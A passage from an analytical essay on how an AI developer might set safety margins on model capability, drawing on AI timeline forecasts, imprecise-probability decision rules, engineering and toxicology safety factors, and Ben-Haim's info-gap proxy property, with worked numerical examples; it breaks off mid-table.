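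The last row supports Ben-Haim's warning about rare events. The developer keeps 95% of its original distribution and assigns the other 5% to the possibility that its test measures the wrong kind of task. That 5% determines almost the whole margin, which is close to the 99-fold margin that covered the full range. The developer has plenty of evidence about ordinary test errors but very little about whether 5% is the right probability for this more serious one.

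δ can be chosen by comparing how bad a shortfall is with how bad unneeded margin is. If every doubling of shortfall is 99 times as bad as every doubling of unneeded margin, the margin with the lowest expected loss is the 99th percentile. If the ratio is 9 to 1, it is the 90th.

### Whose distribution?

Forecasters do publish probability distributions for AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May survey of AI experts and of superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests. Respondents estimated when most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. AGI here means a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional at nearly all the non-physical tasks of every mainly non-physical occupation, and costs no more than five times as much as human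 labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance of this happening before 2100. Assuming that it does, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, expects much faster progress. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) gave a 35–65% chance that an AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028. The group also thought that a "Superhuman AI Researcher", which a company would prefer to a team of the world's best human researchers, would probably arrive during 2027.

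These forecasts are about different things. The AI Futures Project assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, while the Forecasting Research Institute's question includes conditions on price, commercial release and agreement among the panel, all of which could delay the date. The survey also came months before METR's report on Anthropic, which was the biggest influence on the November forecast. But the AI Futures Project sets a higher standard of ability, so the difference in definitions doesn't explain its much earlier date.

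Suppose a developer's safeguards would become inadequate when an AI of roughly this kind arrives, and the developer accepts a 20% chance of that. Multiplying the survey's medians gives about a 20% chance by 2039, so the developer could rely on its safeguards for about 12 years. Under the AI Futures Project's forecast, it couldn't rely on them even through the end of 2027.

Forecasts for the next few months differ less, but still enough to matter. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked experts about METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate, which was 1.5 hours when the survey began. Their median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours, which implies a doubling about every seven months. Yet their median date for reaching eight hours was 2030. Going from 3.4 hours to eight takes 1.2 doublings, so taking at least three years to get there implies a doubling time of 29 months or more.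 These medians come from separate answers, so they don't have to fit on one curve. Over six months, the developer would expect 0.9 doublings at the experts' short-term pace, 0.2 at their long-term pace and 1.7 at Faisal's.

The forecasts also change quickly. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "Automated Coder", an AI that a company would rather keep than its human programmers, from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August the project had three ways of estimating this date, based on time horizons, programmers' productivity and company revenue. Kokotajlo became somewhat more confident because they gave similar answers. Less than three months later, Lifland and colleagues inferred from METR's report that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive of their earlier model distributions had given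 a speed-up that large by November less than a 4% chance. If their inference is right, a developer that had prepared for the 95th percentile of that distribution would have been underprepared.

Other forecasters read the same evidence differently. Zvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and thought much of the sudden change came from people who should have updated months earlier. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argued that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing far shorter tasks in real research than these forecasts suggest. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviewed forecasts from five kinds of expert and found none of them especially reliable. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, judged that most forecasters had been too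 slow over the previous 18 months.

Even a careful forecaster adjusts the ends of the distribution by feel. In August, Brendan Halstead thought the AI Futures Project's model was overconfident in giving an Automated Coder a nearly 90% chance of arriving by January 2035, and cut the figure to 80%. This is a sensible correction for unknown mistakes in the model, but it nearly doubled the chance of a later arrival, which matters because safety margins depend on the ends of the distribution.

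*AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* argues that estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction are not based on any validated method, and that governments should not restrict people's freedom because of them. But it explicitly supports quantitative forecasting in general. A developer's forecast for the next six months is easier to defend, because the next test will show whether it was right, and after several tests the developer will have a track record.

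Bayesians think the developer should still use probabilities when forecasters disagree, by giving each forecaster a weight and averaging their distributions. This is coherent, but it gives the forecaster who expects the fastest progress a lot of influence over a cautious margin. If that forecaster puts the chance of a dangerous jump at 50% and the developer will accept only a 1% chance, the developer has to prepare for the jump unless it gives that forecaster a weight below 2%. The developer would need a good reason to choose a weight of 1% rather than 5%.

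### Lower and upper probabilities

A developer that can't justify a single distribution may still be able to justify a set of them. The lower probability of an event is the smallest probability it has under any distribution in the set, and the upper probability is the largest. For example, the developer might keep the bell curves from the margin calculation but allow any average doubling time from 89 days to seven months. The failure of a three-doubling margin before the next test then has a lower probability of 0.1% and an upper probability of 9%. To reduce the upper probability to 1%, the developer would need a margin of 3.7 doublings, or 13-fold.

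Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, recommends a related method to policymakers. He defines Belief as the strength of the evidence for a claim, and Plausibility as one minus the strength of the evidence against it. His example is a six-sided die with three visible sides, one with a star and two blank. The Belief that a star will come up is 1/6, because only one side is known to have a star. The Plausibility is 4/6, because the three hidden sides might all have stars. Someone who had to give a single probability might say 1/3, based on the visible sides alone. That number would not show the gap between 1/6 and 4/6, which represents ignorance about the hidden sides.

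Lohn records an expert's view as three numbers that add up to one: certainty that a catastrophe will happen (Belief), certainty that it won't, and ignorance. In one study, a sceptical group put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 0.001 and a concerned group put it at 0.25. Lohn shows that both groups could have the same Belief, 0.0005. The sceptics' three numbers could be 0.0005, 0.4995 and 0.5, and the concerned group's 0.0005, 0.0015 and 0.998. The groups would then disagree only about the evidence against a catastrophe and how much is unknown. Lohn doesn't claim they hold these views, since nobody asked them the extra questions needed to find out.

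This distinction helps a developer set a margin. "We have no evidence that the model will pass 320 hours" means only that Belief is low, but a developer could easily mistake it for a reason to feel safe. To justify a narrow margin, the developer needs low Plausibility, which requires evidence that the model *won't* pass 320 hours.

The method is weaker when the developer has to combine several experts. Lohn takes two who are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe:

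| What the rest of each expert's view means | Rule for combining them | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Dempster's or Yager's | 0.32 | 1 |
| Certainty that no catastrophe will happen | Dempster's | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Certainty that no catastrophe will happen | Yager's | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| The same certainty, but each expert is only 30% reliable | Dempster's | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| The same certainty, but each expert is only 30% reliable | Yager's | 0.076 | 0.59 |

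Yager's rule treats conflict between the experts as ignorance, while Dempster's rule removes it and scales up what is left. Both rules assume that the experts have independent evidence. If the experts have read the same articles, Lohn recommends a kind of averaging called logarithmic pooling, which gives a Belief of 0.052 for the two unreliable experts.

Lohn admits that some of these rules can give paradoxical results. When experts disagree, Belief and Plausibility may also stop being lower and upper bounds on a probability, so a developer couldn't always use them in place of the bounds in the margin calculation. He concedes that experts have less practice estimating Belief than probability and may be less accurate. He mainly wants people to communicate uncertainty better, and asking experts for the evidence on each side would partly achieve that without any combination rule.

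### Choosing a plan from a set of probabilities

Under Γ-maximin, the developer finds each plan's worst expected outcome over the set of distributions, Γ, then picks the plan whose worst expected outcome is least bad. The rule is called Γ-minimax when outcomes are losses. It is the same as minimising expected loss if Γ contains only one distribution, and the same as ordinary maximin if Γ contains every possible distribution.

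Maximality is less demanding. The developer rejects a plan only if some other plan has a lower expected loss under every distribution in the set. The remaining plans are called maximal, and there may be several.

Suppose the developer believes that p, the probability of the six-doubling future, is between 10% and 40%. The expected loss is then between 24 and 66 million dollars for the three-doubling margin, between 37 and 58 million for the five-doubling margin, and 80 million for the seven-doubling margin. Γ-minimax selects the five-doubling margin because its highest expected loss, 58 million, is the lowest of the three. Under maximality the developer rejects only the seven-doubling margin, because the three-doubling margin has the lowest expected loss when p is below 29% and the five-doubling margin has the lowest when p is above it.

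The developer doesn't need an exact probability to choose a margin, and more research may not change its decision. If it could show that p was below 25%, the three-doubling margin would be the cheapest throughout that range, and it wouldn't need to settle whether p was 5% or 20%.

### Three methods for testing a herd

*Robust detection of exotic infectious diseases in animal herds* (Troffaes and Gosling, 2011) compares Bayesian analysis, info-gap theory and sets of probabilities on one problem. A herd of 250 animals arrives at customs, and officials must decide how many to test. Testing more animals costs more, and if any animal tests positive, the officials destroy the herd, at a cost of 100,000 units. Letting an infected animal through costs 10 million units. The main unknown is the probability r that any given animal is infected, which is small but can otherwise only be guessed.

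The Bayesian analysis used four distributions for r, with averages from 2 to 16 infections per 10,000 animals. Across these, the best number of animals to test rose from 2 to 10. The risks were much more sensitive to the choice of distribution than this number was. With 10 animals tested, the chance of losing more than the cost of testing and destroying the herd ranged from 3% to 50% across a wider group of distributions.

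In the info-gap analysis, the infection rate r could be anything from zero to a horizon h, and the best number of tests was the one that kept the expected cost below a set limit for the largest h. With a limit of 3 million, that number was 10, which kept the expected cost below the limit for rates up to about 15 infections per 10,000.

The third method used the set of all distributions in which r never exceeds h. At the same h, every number of tests from 1 to 10 was maximal, and the info-gap choice was the most cautious of these. Officials using maximality couldn't rule out running only one test, because the set included distributions in which infection was almost impossible.

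Two theorems explain the agreement. Let L\*(h) be the smallest worst-case expected loss that any plan can achieve at horizon h. By Theorem 1, the info-gap and Γ-minimax choices are the same if the info-gap user's limit on losses equals L\*(h) and L\* is rising at h. By Theorem 2, if L\* keeps rising from horizon zero to h, every plan that is the info-gap choice for some horizon up to h is also maximal at h. Both theorems apply to any family of sets of distributions that grow with h.

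This result applies to the developer's plans A and B if the developer measures loss as the number of doublings by which the safeguards fall short. When growth was estimated at 0.25 doublings a month, with the narrower scale for errors in that estimate, plan A was more robust, with a radius of 1.15. In the worst case at that radius, plan A only just holds and plan B falls short by 0.08 doublings, so a Γ-minimax planner also picks plan A. An earlier min-max planner picked plan B because its worst case was further from the estimate, where even the better plan failed. The result's first condition rules out comparing the plans at that distance.

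The second condition fails if the developer counts only whether the safeguards hold. The worst-case loss is then zero until h reaches a plan's breaking point, where it jumps. When h is below both plans' breaking points, a Γ-minimax planner has no preference between the plans, while an info-gap user prefers the one that breaks at a higher h. Troffaes and Gosling give a similar example and think any reasonable person would agree with the info-gap user. In another of their examples, the losses of two plans jump at the same h. An info-gap user rates the two plans equally although one always has a lower loss, and in this case Troffaes and Gosling agree with the Γ-minimax planner.

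These theorems are a partial defence of info-gap theory. A plan with a large radius is usually not a foolish choice, because no other plan beats it under every distribution in the set. But the same was true of testing one animal and of testing ten, so being maximal is only a weak reason to choose a plan. The theorems also take h as given, and a developer that doesn't know how wrong its estimate might be cannot know which h describes its situation.

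The info-gap question can still be useful when the developer asks it about a distribution instead of a single growth rate. With the bell curves used earlier and a three-doubling margin, the chance of failure stays below 5% as long as average growth is no more than 1.84 doublings over the six months, which is 22% above the developer's estimate of 1.5. When the calculation ignored spread and test error, the same margin was enough for growth up to 100% above the estimate.

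### Where the bounds come from

To use a set of probabilities, the developer has to put bounds on them. In the example with three margins, the developer can reject the smallest only if it can show that p is above 29%, and the largest only if it can show that p is below 71%. If it can show neither, all three margins remain, and Γ-minimax selects the largest, just as maximin did.

Using every published forecast as the set would avoid choosing between forecasters, but someone would still have to decide who counts as a forecaster. Under Γ-minimax, the developer's margin would depend entirely on the forecaster whose probabilities most supported a larger margin, however many others disagreed. Excluding that forecaster would require an argument about their evidence or their record.

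The developer has better evidence for some bounds than for others. For growth, it can start from measured doubling times and from METR's range of 1.3 to 3 for Anthropic's acceleration, then widen the bounds to allow for mistakes. It has much less evidence about the chance that its test measures the wrong kind of task, or that someone will find a new way round its safeguards. In the margin calculation, a 5% chance of a badly misleading test raised the margin from 9-fold to 91-fold. If the developer can say only that this chance is between zero and 5%, a cautious rule will set the margin at 91-fold.

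## The case for fixed safety factors learned from failures

Structural engineers can't give a good probability that their own calculations are wrong, yet they have to decide how strong to make a bridge. They make it stronger than the calculations require, by a multiple that their profession has agreed on in advance:

safety factor = capacity / expected load.

A bridge with a safety factor of 2 can carry twice the greatest load its designers expect. In the AI example, the capability limit corresponds to the most the bridge can carry and the model's capability corresponds to the load, so a developer with an eightfold margin has a safety factor of 8.

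### Where the numbers came from

People have probably always built with some strength in reserve, but in *Safe Design* (2006), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson dates numerical safety factors to the second half of the 19th century. In the 1860s, for example, a German railway engineer recommended a factor of 2 for parts under tension.

US regulations now require an airliner's structure to withstand 1.5 times its limit load, which is roughly the greatest load designers expect in service. According to *The Ultimate Factor of Safety for Aircraft and Spacecraft*, by the NASA engineers Zipay, Modlin and Larsen, designers in the 1920s used a factor of about 2. The US Air Corps introduced 1.5 in 1930, at first only for loads on the tail, and made it a formal design requirement in 1934. Engineers had noticed that aircraft with a factor of about 1.5 were flying safely, so they learned the number from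 successes as well as failures, rather than from any single calculation.

Toxicologists use a much larger factor. They divide the highest dose that causes no observed harm in laboratory animals by 100 to get a daily dose they consider acceptable for people. Lehman and Fitzhugh proposed this in 1954, and an international committee on food additives adopted it in 1957. *Dispelling urban myths about default uncertainty factors in chemical risk assessment* (Martin, Scholze and Kortenkamp, 2013) describes the original choice of 100 as arbitrary. Toxicologists later explained it as a factor of 10 for differences between animals and people, multiplied by 10 for differences among people. When one researcher divided these factors further in 1993, he chose values that still multiplied to 100, so that his scheme "would not require a cataclysmic re-evaluation of all possible toxicants".

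The evidence for the hundredfold factor is weaker than the evidence for 1.5. Toxicologists generally want a chemical to harm at most one person in 100,000 to one in a million, a rate far too low to detect in animal experiments. Martin and colleagues conclude that nobody can say whether the factor achieves this. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis* describes how researchers compared the default factors with data on many chemicals, but they did so decades after regulators had started using the factors.

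### What a safety factor protects against

Hansson lists five things that engineers intend safety factors to cover: loads higher than expected, materials weaker than expected, imperfect theory, unknown ways of failing, and human error. Engineers can often describe loads and materials with probability distributions, although they rarely have enough data on extreme values. The other three are mistakes in the theory or in how people apply it. Hansson doubts that anyone could accurately adjust a calculation for the possibility that the calculation itself is wrong.

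Hansson imagines a shipbuilder with a convincing plan for an unsinkable ship. A probabilistic analysis shows that lifeboats would cost over $1 billion for each life they could be expected to save. Hansson thinks a good engineer would install them anyway, because the analysis may be wrong, and leaving them out would then be disastrous.

This is a good argument for some protection that doesn't depend on the analysis, but it doesn't establish how much. The possibility that a calculation is wrong could justify an eightfold margin or an eightyfold one. The argument is most persuasive when the extra protection requires little sacrifice. Zipay and colleagues estimate that lowering the aircraft factor from 1.5 to 1.4 would save only about 4% of the structure's weight, whereas an AI developer may have to withhold a useful model to double the margin again.

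The NASA engineers also reject much of Hansson's list. They say the factor covers loads above the limit, the extra bending those loads cause, and parts slightly thinner than the analysis assumed, but not mistakes in the analysis, poor design, variation in materials or manufacturing errors. If the factor saves an aircraft with badly drilled holes, they call this "merely a serendipitous occurrence".

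Hansson is right that spare strength can compensate for errors nobody foresaw, because a stronger wing withstands extra stress whatever its cause. But if an error in the analysis has already used up half of the reserve, only half remains for a storm. An AI developer can overlook this by counting its full eightfold margin twice, once as protection against test error and again as protection against growth in capabilities.

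### Safety factors and probabilistic design

Some engineers would replace safety factors with probabilities of failure. *Safety, Reliability and Structural Design* argues that the value of a safety factor means nothing on its own, because load and strength both vary.

In a simple model from Zipay and colleagues, the loads on an aircraft follow a bell curve centred on zero, and the aircraft breaks at exactly 1.5 times its limit load. If the designers set the limit load at three standard deviations, the aircraft breaks at 4.5 standard deviations, and the chance that a given load breaks it is about 3 in a million. If they set it at two, the chance is about 1,350 in a million. The second aircraft is about 400 times as likely to break, even though both have a safety factor of 1.5.

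In *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?* (2011), Neelke Doorn and Hansson see the two methods as complementary. They think probabilistic analysis is particularly useful for setting priorities and judging the effect of safety measures. But in most applications, the uncertainties prevent it from giving an objective probability of failure, and engineers still need safety factors for dangers to which they can't assign a meaningful probability.

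Probabilistic design also involves arbitrary choices. *Structural reliability codes for probabilistic design* reports that two roughly equally justifiable codes can imply costs of failure that differ by several orders of magnitude. Many engineers therefore combine probabilistic methods with safety factors. The Netherlands introduced risk-based standards for its flood defences in 2017, and assessors there can use either safety factors or a full probabilistic analysis (Schweckendiek and Slomp, 2018, *Risk-based safety standards and safety assessment tools in the Netherlands*).

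### Dividing the margin by the uncertainty

The United States stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1992 but still has to judge whether its weapons would work. In 2001, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, its weapons laboratories began developing a method called quantification of margins and uncertainties (QMU). Analysts divide a nuclear explosion into stages and check each one separately. For a stage to succeed, some quantity must exceed a threshold. The analysts estimate the quantity, V, and the threshold, T, and calculate

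M = V − T and U = U₁ + U₂,

where U₁ is how far the true quantity might be below its estimate and U₂ is how far the true threshold might be above its own. If the ratio M/U is greater than 1, the stage should succeed even with both errors at their worst. The laboratories want it to be well above 1, because they know that U is itself an estimate.

An AI developer could do the same calculation in doublings. Suppose it has a margin of three doublings and expects growth to use up 1.5 of them before the next test, so M is 1.5. It allows one doubling each for test error, faster growth than expected and a mistake about the capability limit, so U is 3 and M/U is 0.5. To raise M/U to 1, the developer would need a margin of 4.5 doublings, or about 23-fold.

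This is closely related to info-gap theory. Plan A's robustness radius of 1.15 came from the same formula, dividing the 1.5 doublings to spare after expected growth by error scales that added up to 1.3. But an info-gap user chooses the scales only to compare different kinds of error, while the weapons laboratories try to make U large enough to include every credible error. The laboratories can therefore say how large the ratio has to be, but they must defend their judgment of which errors are credible.

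The US National Research Council's *Use of the QMU Methodology*, a review written for Congress, calls this method "a sound and valuable framework", but it also identifies problems, most of them with U. The laboratories' simulations leave out some physical processes, perhaps including important ones that nobody has recognised. The errors may have no firm upper bound. The laboratories had not agreed whether U should mean one standard deviation or two, and they relied heavily on expert judgment to estimate it. Their list of stages to check was also incomplete.

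How an AI developer defines U could easily change its decision. If the three allowances of one doubling each represent two standard deviations, switching to one standard deviation halves U and raises the ratio from 0.5 to 1. If the developer keeps two standard deviations but treats the errors as independent, U becomes √(1² + 1² + 1²), or about 1.73 doublings, and the ratio is 0.87.

### Whether AI developers could learn a factor

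A profession can learn a reliable safety factor if it has many comparable cases, can survive and study its failures, and faces loads that don't increase greatly between inspections. AI developers have difficulty, to varying degrees, with each of these conditions.

Aircraft engineers can compare thousands of flights by similar aircraft, but an AI developer has built only a few models and usually intends the next to be more capable than all of them. The National Research Council considered a similar problem with new nuclear warheads. It concluded that the weapons laboratories could in principle certify a warhead without a nuclear test if its design was "close" enough to designs they had already tested, and it asked them to find ways of measuring closeness. An AI developer would have to show that its new model is close to earlier ones in capability, which is what the developer is trying to increase.

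Running many copies of a model doesn't solve this. The National Research Council describes two situations in which someone might say that a device has a 90% chance of working. In one, loose manufacturing means that nine devices out of ten work, so using two raises the chance of at least one success to 99%. In the other, the devices are practically identical and experts are 90% confident that they all work, so a second device adds nothing. Copies of an AI model are much more like the identical devices, since they have the same abilities. If a million copies run without an accident, that is good evidence about that model in those conditions, but it isn't equivalent to testing a million different models.

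Developers have seen some kinds of failure many times. For example, people constantly try to get round the filters on public AI systems, and a developer could learn from their attempts how much spare protection it needs against ordinary misuse. It would have less reason to use the same safety factor for a danger that only more capable models present.

Zipay and colleagues list airliners that broke up in storms and others that survived loads beyond their limits. In 1985, a Boeing 747 fell 30,000 feet in under two and a half minutes, with forces of up to 5g, before the captain regained control. Engineers can learn from both kinds of event, but they learn less when nothing goes wrong. *Risk Analysis in Civil Engineering* points out that most structures don't collapse, so engineers generally don't know how much reserve strength those structures have.

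A developer whose safeguards have never failed has no failures from which to learn a safety factor. It can pay experts to attack the safeguards until they fail, much as aircraft makers load a test wing until it breaks. This is probably the best way to find the capability limit, but it finds the limit only for attacks those experts think of. The developer may never notice a real failure, such as theft of the model, and a large enough failure could do irreversible harm before anyone learned from it.

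A fixed safety factor relies on a stable load, and even aircraft loads can outgrow the original design. AFGROW gives the example of the B-47, an American bomber whose gross weight rose 65%, from 125,000 to 206,700 pounds, over three production models. Crews also began flying new manoeuvres to toss bombs. The US Air Force's programme for monitoring aircraft structural integrity began with the B-47.

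AI capability grows much faster than that. The table shows how long different safety factors would last if the developer applied them to today's capability and its test was accurate.

| Safety factor | In doublings | Used up if doubling takes 7 months | Used up if doubling takes 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 (aircraft) | 0.58 | 4.1 months | 2.1 months |
| 2 (early railway parts) | 1 | 7 months | 3.6 months |
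| 8 (the developer's margin) | 3 | 21 months | 11 months |
| 100 (toxicology) | 6.6 | 47 months | 24 months |

Aircraft designers apply their safety factor to the greatest load they expect during service, not to the load on the day of delivery. A developer could forecast the model's capability at the next test and multiply that forecast by a safety factor. The factor would then have to cover only errors in the forecast, but the developer would have to choose a growth rate to make the forecast.

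### Whether a crude factor is better than none

Developers can reply that they have to choose some margin, and that a crude factor is better than none. Clausen and Cantwell, in *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules*, see such rules as ways of making decisions from incomplete data, not as standards for whether a decision is right. They think people use these rules partly because the rules are simple and decisions often can't wait. For AI, a fixed factor has the further advantage that if the developer or a regulator sets it before the test results arrive, managers will find it harder to reduce the margin when they want to release a model. Some AI companies already write such buffers into their policies.

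The reply is right, but a number borrowed from another field would be a poor choice. The aircraft factor of 1.5 wouldn't cover an ordinary factor-of-two test error. Developers would do better to copy the way toxicologists divide their factor into parts. Using the same allowances as before, a developer would multiply 2.8 for expected growth by 2 for test error, 2 for faster growth and 2 for a mistake about the capability limit. The total is about 23, the same margin that gave an M/U of 1. If better tests halved the possible test error, measured in doublings, the total would fall to 16. If the test might be measuring the wrong kind of task, which needed a factor of 24 by itself, the total would rise to about 270. Others could dispute each part separately, and the developer could replace any part when better evidence arrived.

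People also tend to keep using crude factors after the reasons for them no longer apply. NASA's factor of 1.4 for spacecraft came from a study of one booster, and the engineers meant it to be used with another requirement that limited permanent bending. Zipay and colleagues report that NASA's programmes kept the 1.4 but accepted a weaker version of the other requirement. They also say that a factor of 2, allowed for certain untested parts of spacecraft, became an informal rule that some engineers used to justify not testing at all. A developer that adopts a temporary factor of 23 should therefore record which errors it covers and when it expires, or later staff may treat the number as evidence that the safeguards work.

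## Whether a larger robustness radius means a better chance of safety

A developer may also want to treat a large robustness radius as evidence that its safeguards will hold. Ben-Haim has tried to show when this would be justified. Calculating the radius requires no probabilities, but he argues that the plan with the larger radius is often more likely to succeed. If he is right, a developer could improve its chance of staying under the capability limit without knowing what that chance is.

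He calls this the proxy property, because the radius stands in for a probability that nobody can calculate. For two plans with radii α̂₁ and α̂₂ and chances of success P₁ and P₂, it means that

α̂₁ > α̂₂ if and only if P₁ > P₂.

Ben-Haim has made the claim with varying confidence. In *Info-Gaps Methods for Decision Support* (2007), he announced theorems stating that a robust decision "has a better probability of survival" than one that aims for the best predicted outcome. In a 2012 abstract on Technion's list of his papers, he wrote that a more robust decision is "sometimes" more likely to succeed. In his 2016 slides, *Non probabilistic betting*, he changed this to "(often)". He was still teaching the idea in December 2024, when his lecture *The Optimizer's Curse* included a section on the proxy property.

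### The theorem about forecasts

Theorem 1 of Ben-Haim's 2009 forecasting paper shows that a forecaster can sometimes gain robustness by moving away from the number that best fits past data. Theorem 2 concerns whether doing so also makes the forecast more likely to be close enough to the truth.

Suppose the true outcome exceeds the best-fitting forecast by u, the forecaster raises that forecast by δ, and they can accept an error of up to ε. The raised forecast succeeds if u lies between δ − ε and δ + ε. Raising it slightly more adds some outcomes at the top of this range and loses some at the bottom. So the chance of success rises if f(δ + ε) is greater than f(δ − ε), where f is the unknown probability density of u, which is higher where values are more likely.

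The uncertainty sets may also lean one way. Let θc(α) be the furthest that u can rise above zero within the set for α, and θa(α) the furthest it can fall below zero. Ben-Haim calls the sets and the distribution coherent if

[θc(α) − θa(α)] × [f(δ + ε) − f(δ − ε)] ≥ 0 for every α > 0,

and the product is positive for at least one α. In plain words, if the forecaster's sets leave more room for high outcomes than for low ones, then an outcome at the top edge of the acceptable band must be more likely than one at the bottom edge. If the product is zero or negative throughout, and negative at least once, the sets and the distribution are anti-coherent.

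By Theorem 2, when the sets and the distribution are coherent, a small change to the forecast that increases robustness also increases the chance of success. When they are anti-coherent, the same change *reduces* the chance of success. (Both results require some robustness to start with, and a smaller adjustment than the one that makes the forecast most robust.)

Suppose past data suggest that a model's capability will grow by 1.5 doublings in six months, and a developer needs a forecast within half a doubling of the truth. The developer suspects that growth will speed up, so its uncertainty sets extend only upward from 1.5. With α measured in doublings, a forecast of 1.5 has a radius of 0.5 and a forecast of 1.75 has a radius of 0.75. The table shows how often each forecast would be close enough if growth followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5.

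| True average growth | Forecast of 1.5 succeeds | Forecast of 1.75 succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 doublings (coherent) | 48% | 62% |
| 1 doubling (anti-coherent) | 48% | 30% |

The developer would calculate the same radii whether or not growth slows down, because they depend on what it suspects about growth and not on what growth actually does. If growth does slow down, the forecast with the larger radius gives a lower chance of safety.

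The theorem is correct, but its coherence condition already contains much of its conclusion. The difference f(δ + ε) − f(δ − ε) is the rate at which the chance of success changes as the forecaster raises the forecast. Assuming coherence therefore means assuming that moving the forecast in the direction the sets lean will raise the chance of success. Ben-Haim proves that this move also increases robustness, but a forecaster who could confirm coherence would already know which way to move the forecast.

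### The general version

*Robust satisficing and the probability of survival* (Ben-Haim, 2014) extends the claim from forecasts to decisions in general and gives necessary and sufficient conditions for it to hold. Ben-Haim's 2011 working paper, *When is Non-Probabilistic Robustness a Good Probabilistic Bet?*, has nearly the same abstract and sets out the proofs. They cover decisions with one uncertain number, where the outcome never improves as that number rises (or never improves as it falls).

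Take the case where higher is worse, as with AI growth. Let bᵢ be plan i's breaking point, the highest value at which it still meets its requirement. Let F(b | i) be the probability, if the developer adopts plan i, that the true value is no higher than b. And let mᵢ(α) be the highest value in the set the developer uses for plan i at horizon α. The sets and the distribution are coherent if one of the two plans, i, beats the other, j, on both of these comparisons:

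F(bᵢ | i) > F(bⱼ | j)

bᵢ − mᵢ(α) > bⱼ − mⱼ(α), with α equal to either plan's radius.

Ben-Haim's Proposition 1 is that the proxy property holds if and only if the sets and the distribution are coherent. F(bᵢ | i) is plan i's chance of success, and by his lemmas, the comparison of the sets holds exactly when plan i has the larger radius. Coherence therefore means that the plan with the larger radius also has the better chance of success. This is the proxy property itself, so the proposition is less informative than it sounds. The results a developer might use are the special cases in which the developer can establish coherence without knowing F.

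### One unknown

Proposition 2 covers the simplest of these cases. If the choice of plan affects neither the distribution nor the sets, coherence holds for any distribution.

Suppose the developer is unsure only about growth. Plan A (a three-doubling margin and a six-month review) fails if growth exceeds 0.5 doublings a month, and plan B (two doublings and three months) fails if it exceeds 0.67. If the developer estimates growth at 0.25 doublings a month, plan A has a radius of 1.0 and plan B 1.67. The table shows the chance that each plan's safeguards hold under four very different distributions.

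| Distribution of monthly growth, in doublings | Plan A holds | Plan B holds |
|---|---|---|
| Bell curve, average 0.25, standard deviation 0.1 | 99.4% | over 99.9% |
| Anything from 0 to 1, equally likely | 50% | 67% |
| Bell curve, average 0.6, standard deviation 0.1 | 16% | 75% |
| 20% chance of 0.3, 80% chance of 0.8 | 20% | 20% |

Plan B is at least as likely to hold as plan A, because it holds at every growth rate at which plan A holds. They are equally likely to hold only if growth has no chance of falling between their breaking points. The developer can conclude this without knowing any probabilities.

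The theorem only ranks plans, though. Plan B's radius is 1.67 in every row, while its chance of holding ranges from 20% to almost 100%. Ben-Haim says people can use the theorem to raise their chance of success but not to find out what that chance is. In his example of catching a plane, being early is inconvenient and being late is terrible, so allowing more time always makes a traveller more robust and more likely to catch the flight. The theorem doesn't identify a point at which to stop adding time, or safety margin in general.

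Ben-Haim also uses the theorem to argue against choosing the plan with the best predicted outcome. He imagines an animal with one foraging session left that needs 0.95 units of energy to survive. Its present site would provide exactly 1 unit over the whole session. Another site would probably provide 1.1, but that estimate is very uncertain. Moving after a tenth of the session has a higher predicted total than moving after four tenths, 1.09 units against 1.06. But the animal survives the early move only if the new site would provide at least 0.94 units over a full session, while 0.92 is enough for the later move. The later move is therefore more robust and at least as likely to keep the animal alive, so choosing between the two by predicted total would be a mistake. Staying put would be safer still, because it guarantees 1 unit.

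Sniedovich replies to examples like this in *Review # 30* (2011), where he considers problems in which one plan can withstand every value that another can. The plan that can withstand more must then be at least as likely to succeed, under any distribution. He calls such problems trivial because the plans' breaking points already rank them. The breaking points do rank plans A and B, but "trivial" is too dismissive, since people who choose by predicted outcome get these problems wrong.

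### When the plan changes the growth rate

Even with one unknown, the plan with the larger radius can have the worse chance of safety if the choice of plan affects growth. Suppose that frequent reviews make managers comfortable with training faster, so that growth averages 0.4 doublings a month under plan A and 0.6 under plan B, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. Plan A then has an 84% chance of holding, and plan B has a 75% chance. A developer that used the estimate of 0.25 for both plans would still calculate a radius of 1.0 for plan A and 1.67 for plan B, and choose plan B.

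The developer could correct this by adding 0.2 to its estimate for plan B. Plan A would then have 0.25 to spare before it failed and plan B would have 0.22, so plan A would correctly rank higher, even though both estimates would still be 0.15 too low. The developer needs to know how much the plan changes growth, but not the average growth rate or the shape of the distribution.

This is an instance of Ben-Haim's Proposition 3, which applies when a formula can convert the unknown under each plan into a quantity whose distribution is the same for every plan. He calls this standardization. If the mean and standard deviation both change with the plan, the formula can subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation. This works for normal, uniform and several other distributions. The sets must then contain the values for which the converted quantity is within α of zero.

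### Two unknowns

The proxy property is much less reliable when the developer is unsure about two things. Here x is again the test error in doublings, and g is the monthly growth. Plan A holds if x + 6g ≤ 3, and plan B holds if x + 3g ≤ 2. With estimates of x = 0 and g = 0.25, and scales of 1 for x and 0.05 for g, plan A has a radius of 1.15, larger than plan B's 1.09.

Now suppose x and g follow independent bell curves. The standard deviation of x is 0.5 throughout.

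| Average x | Average g | Standard deviation of g | Plan A fails | Plan B fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.025 | 0.2% | 0.7% |
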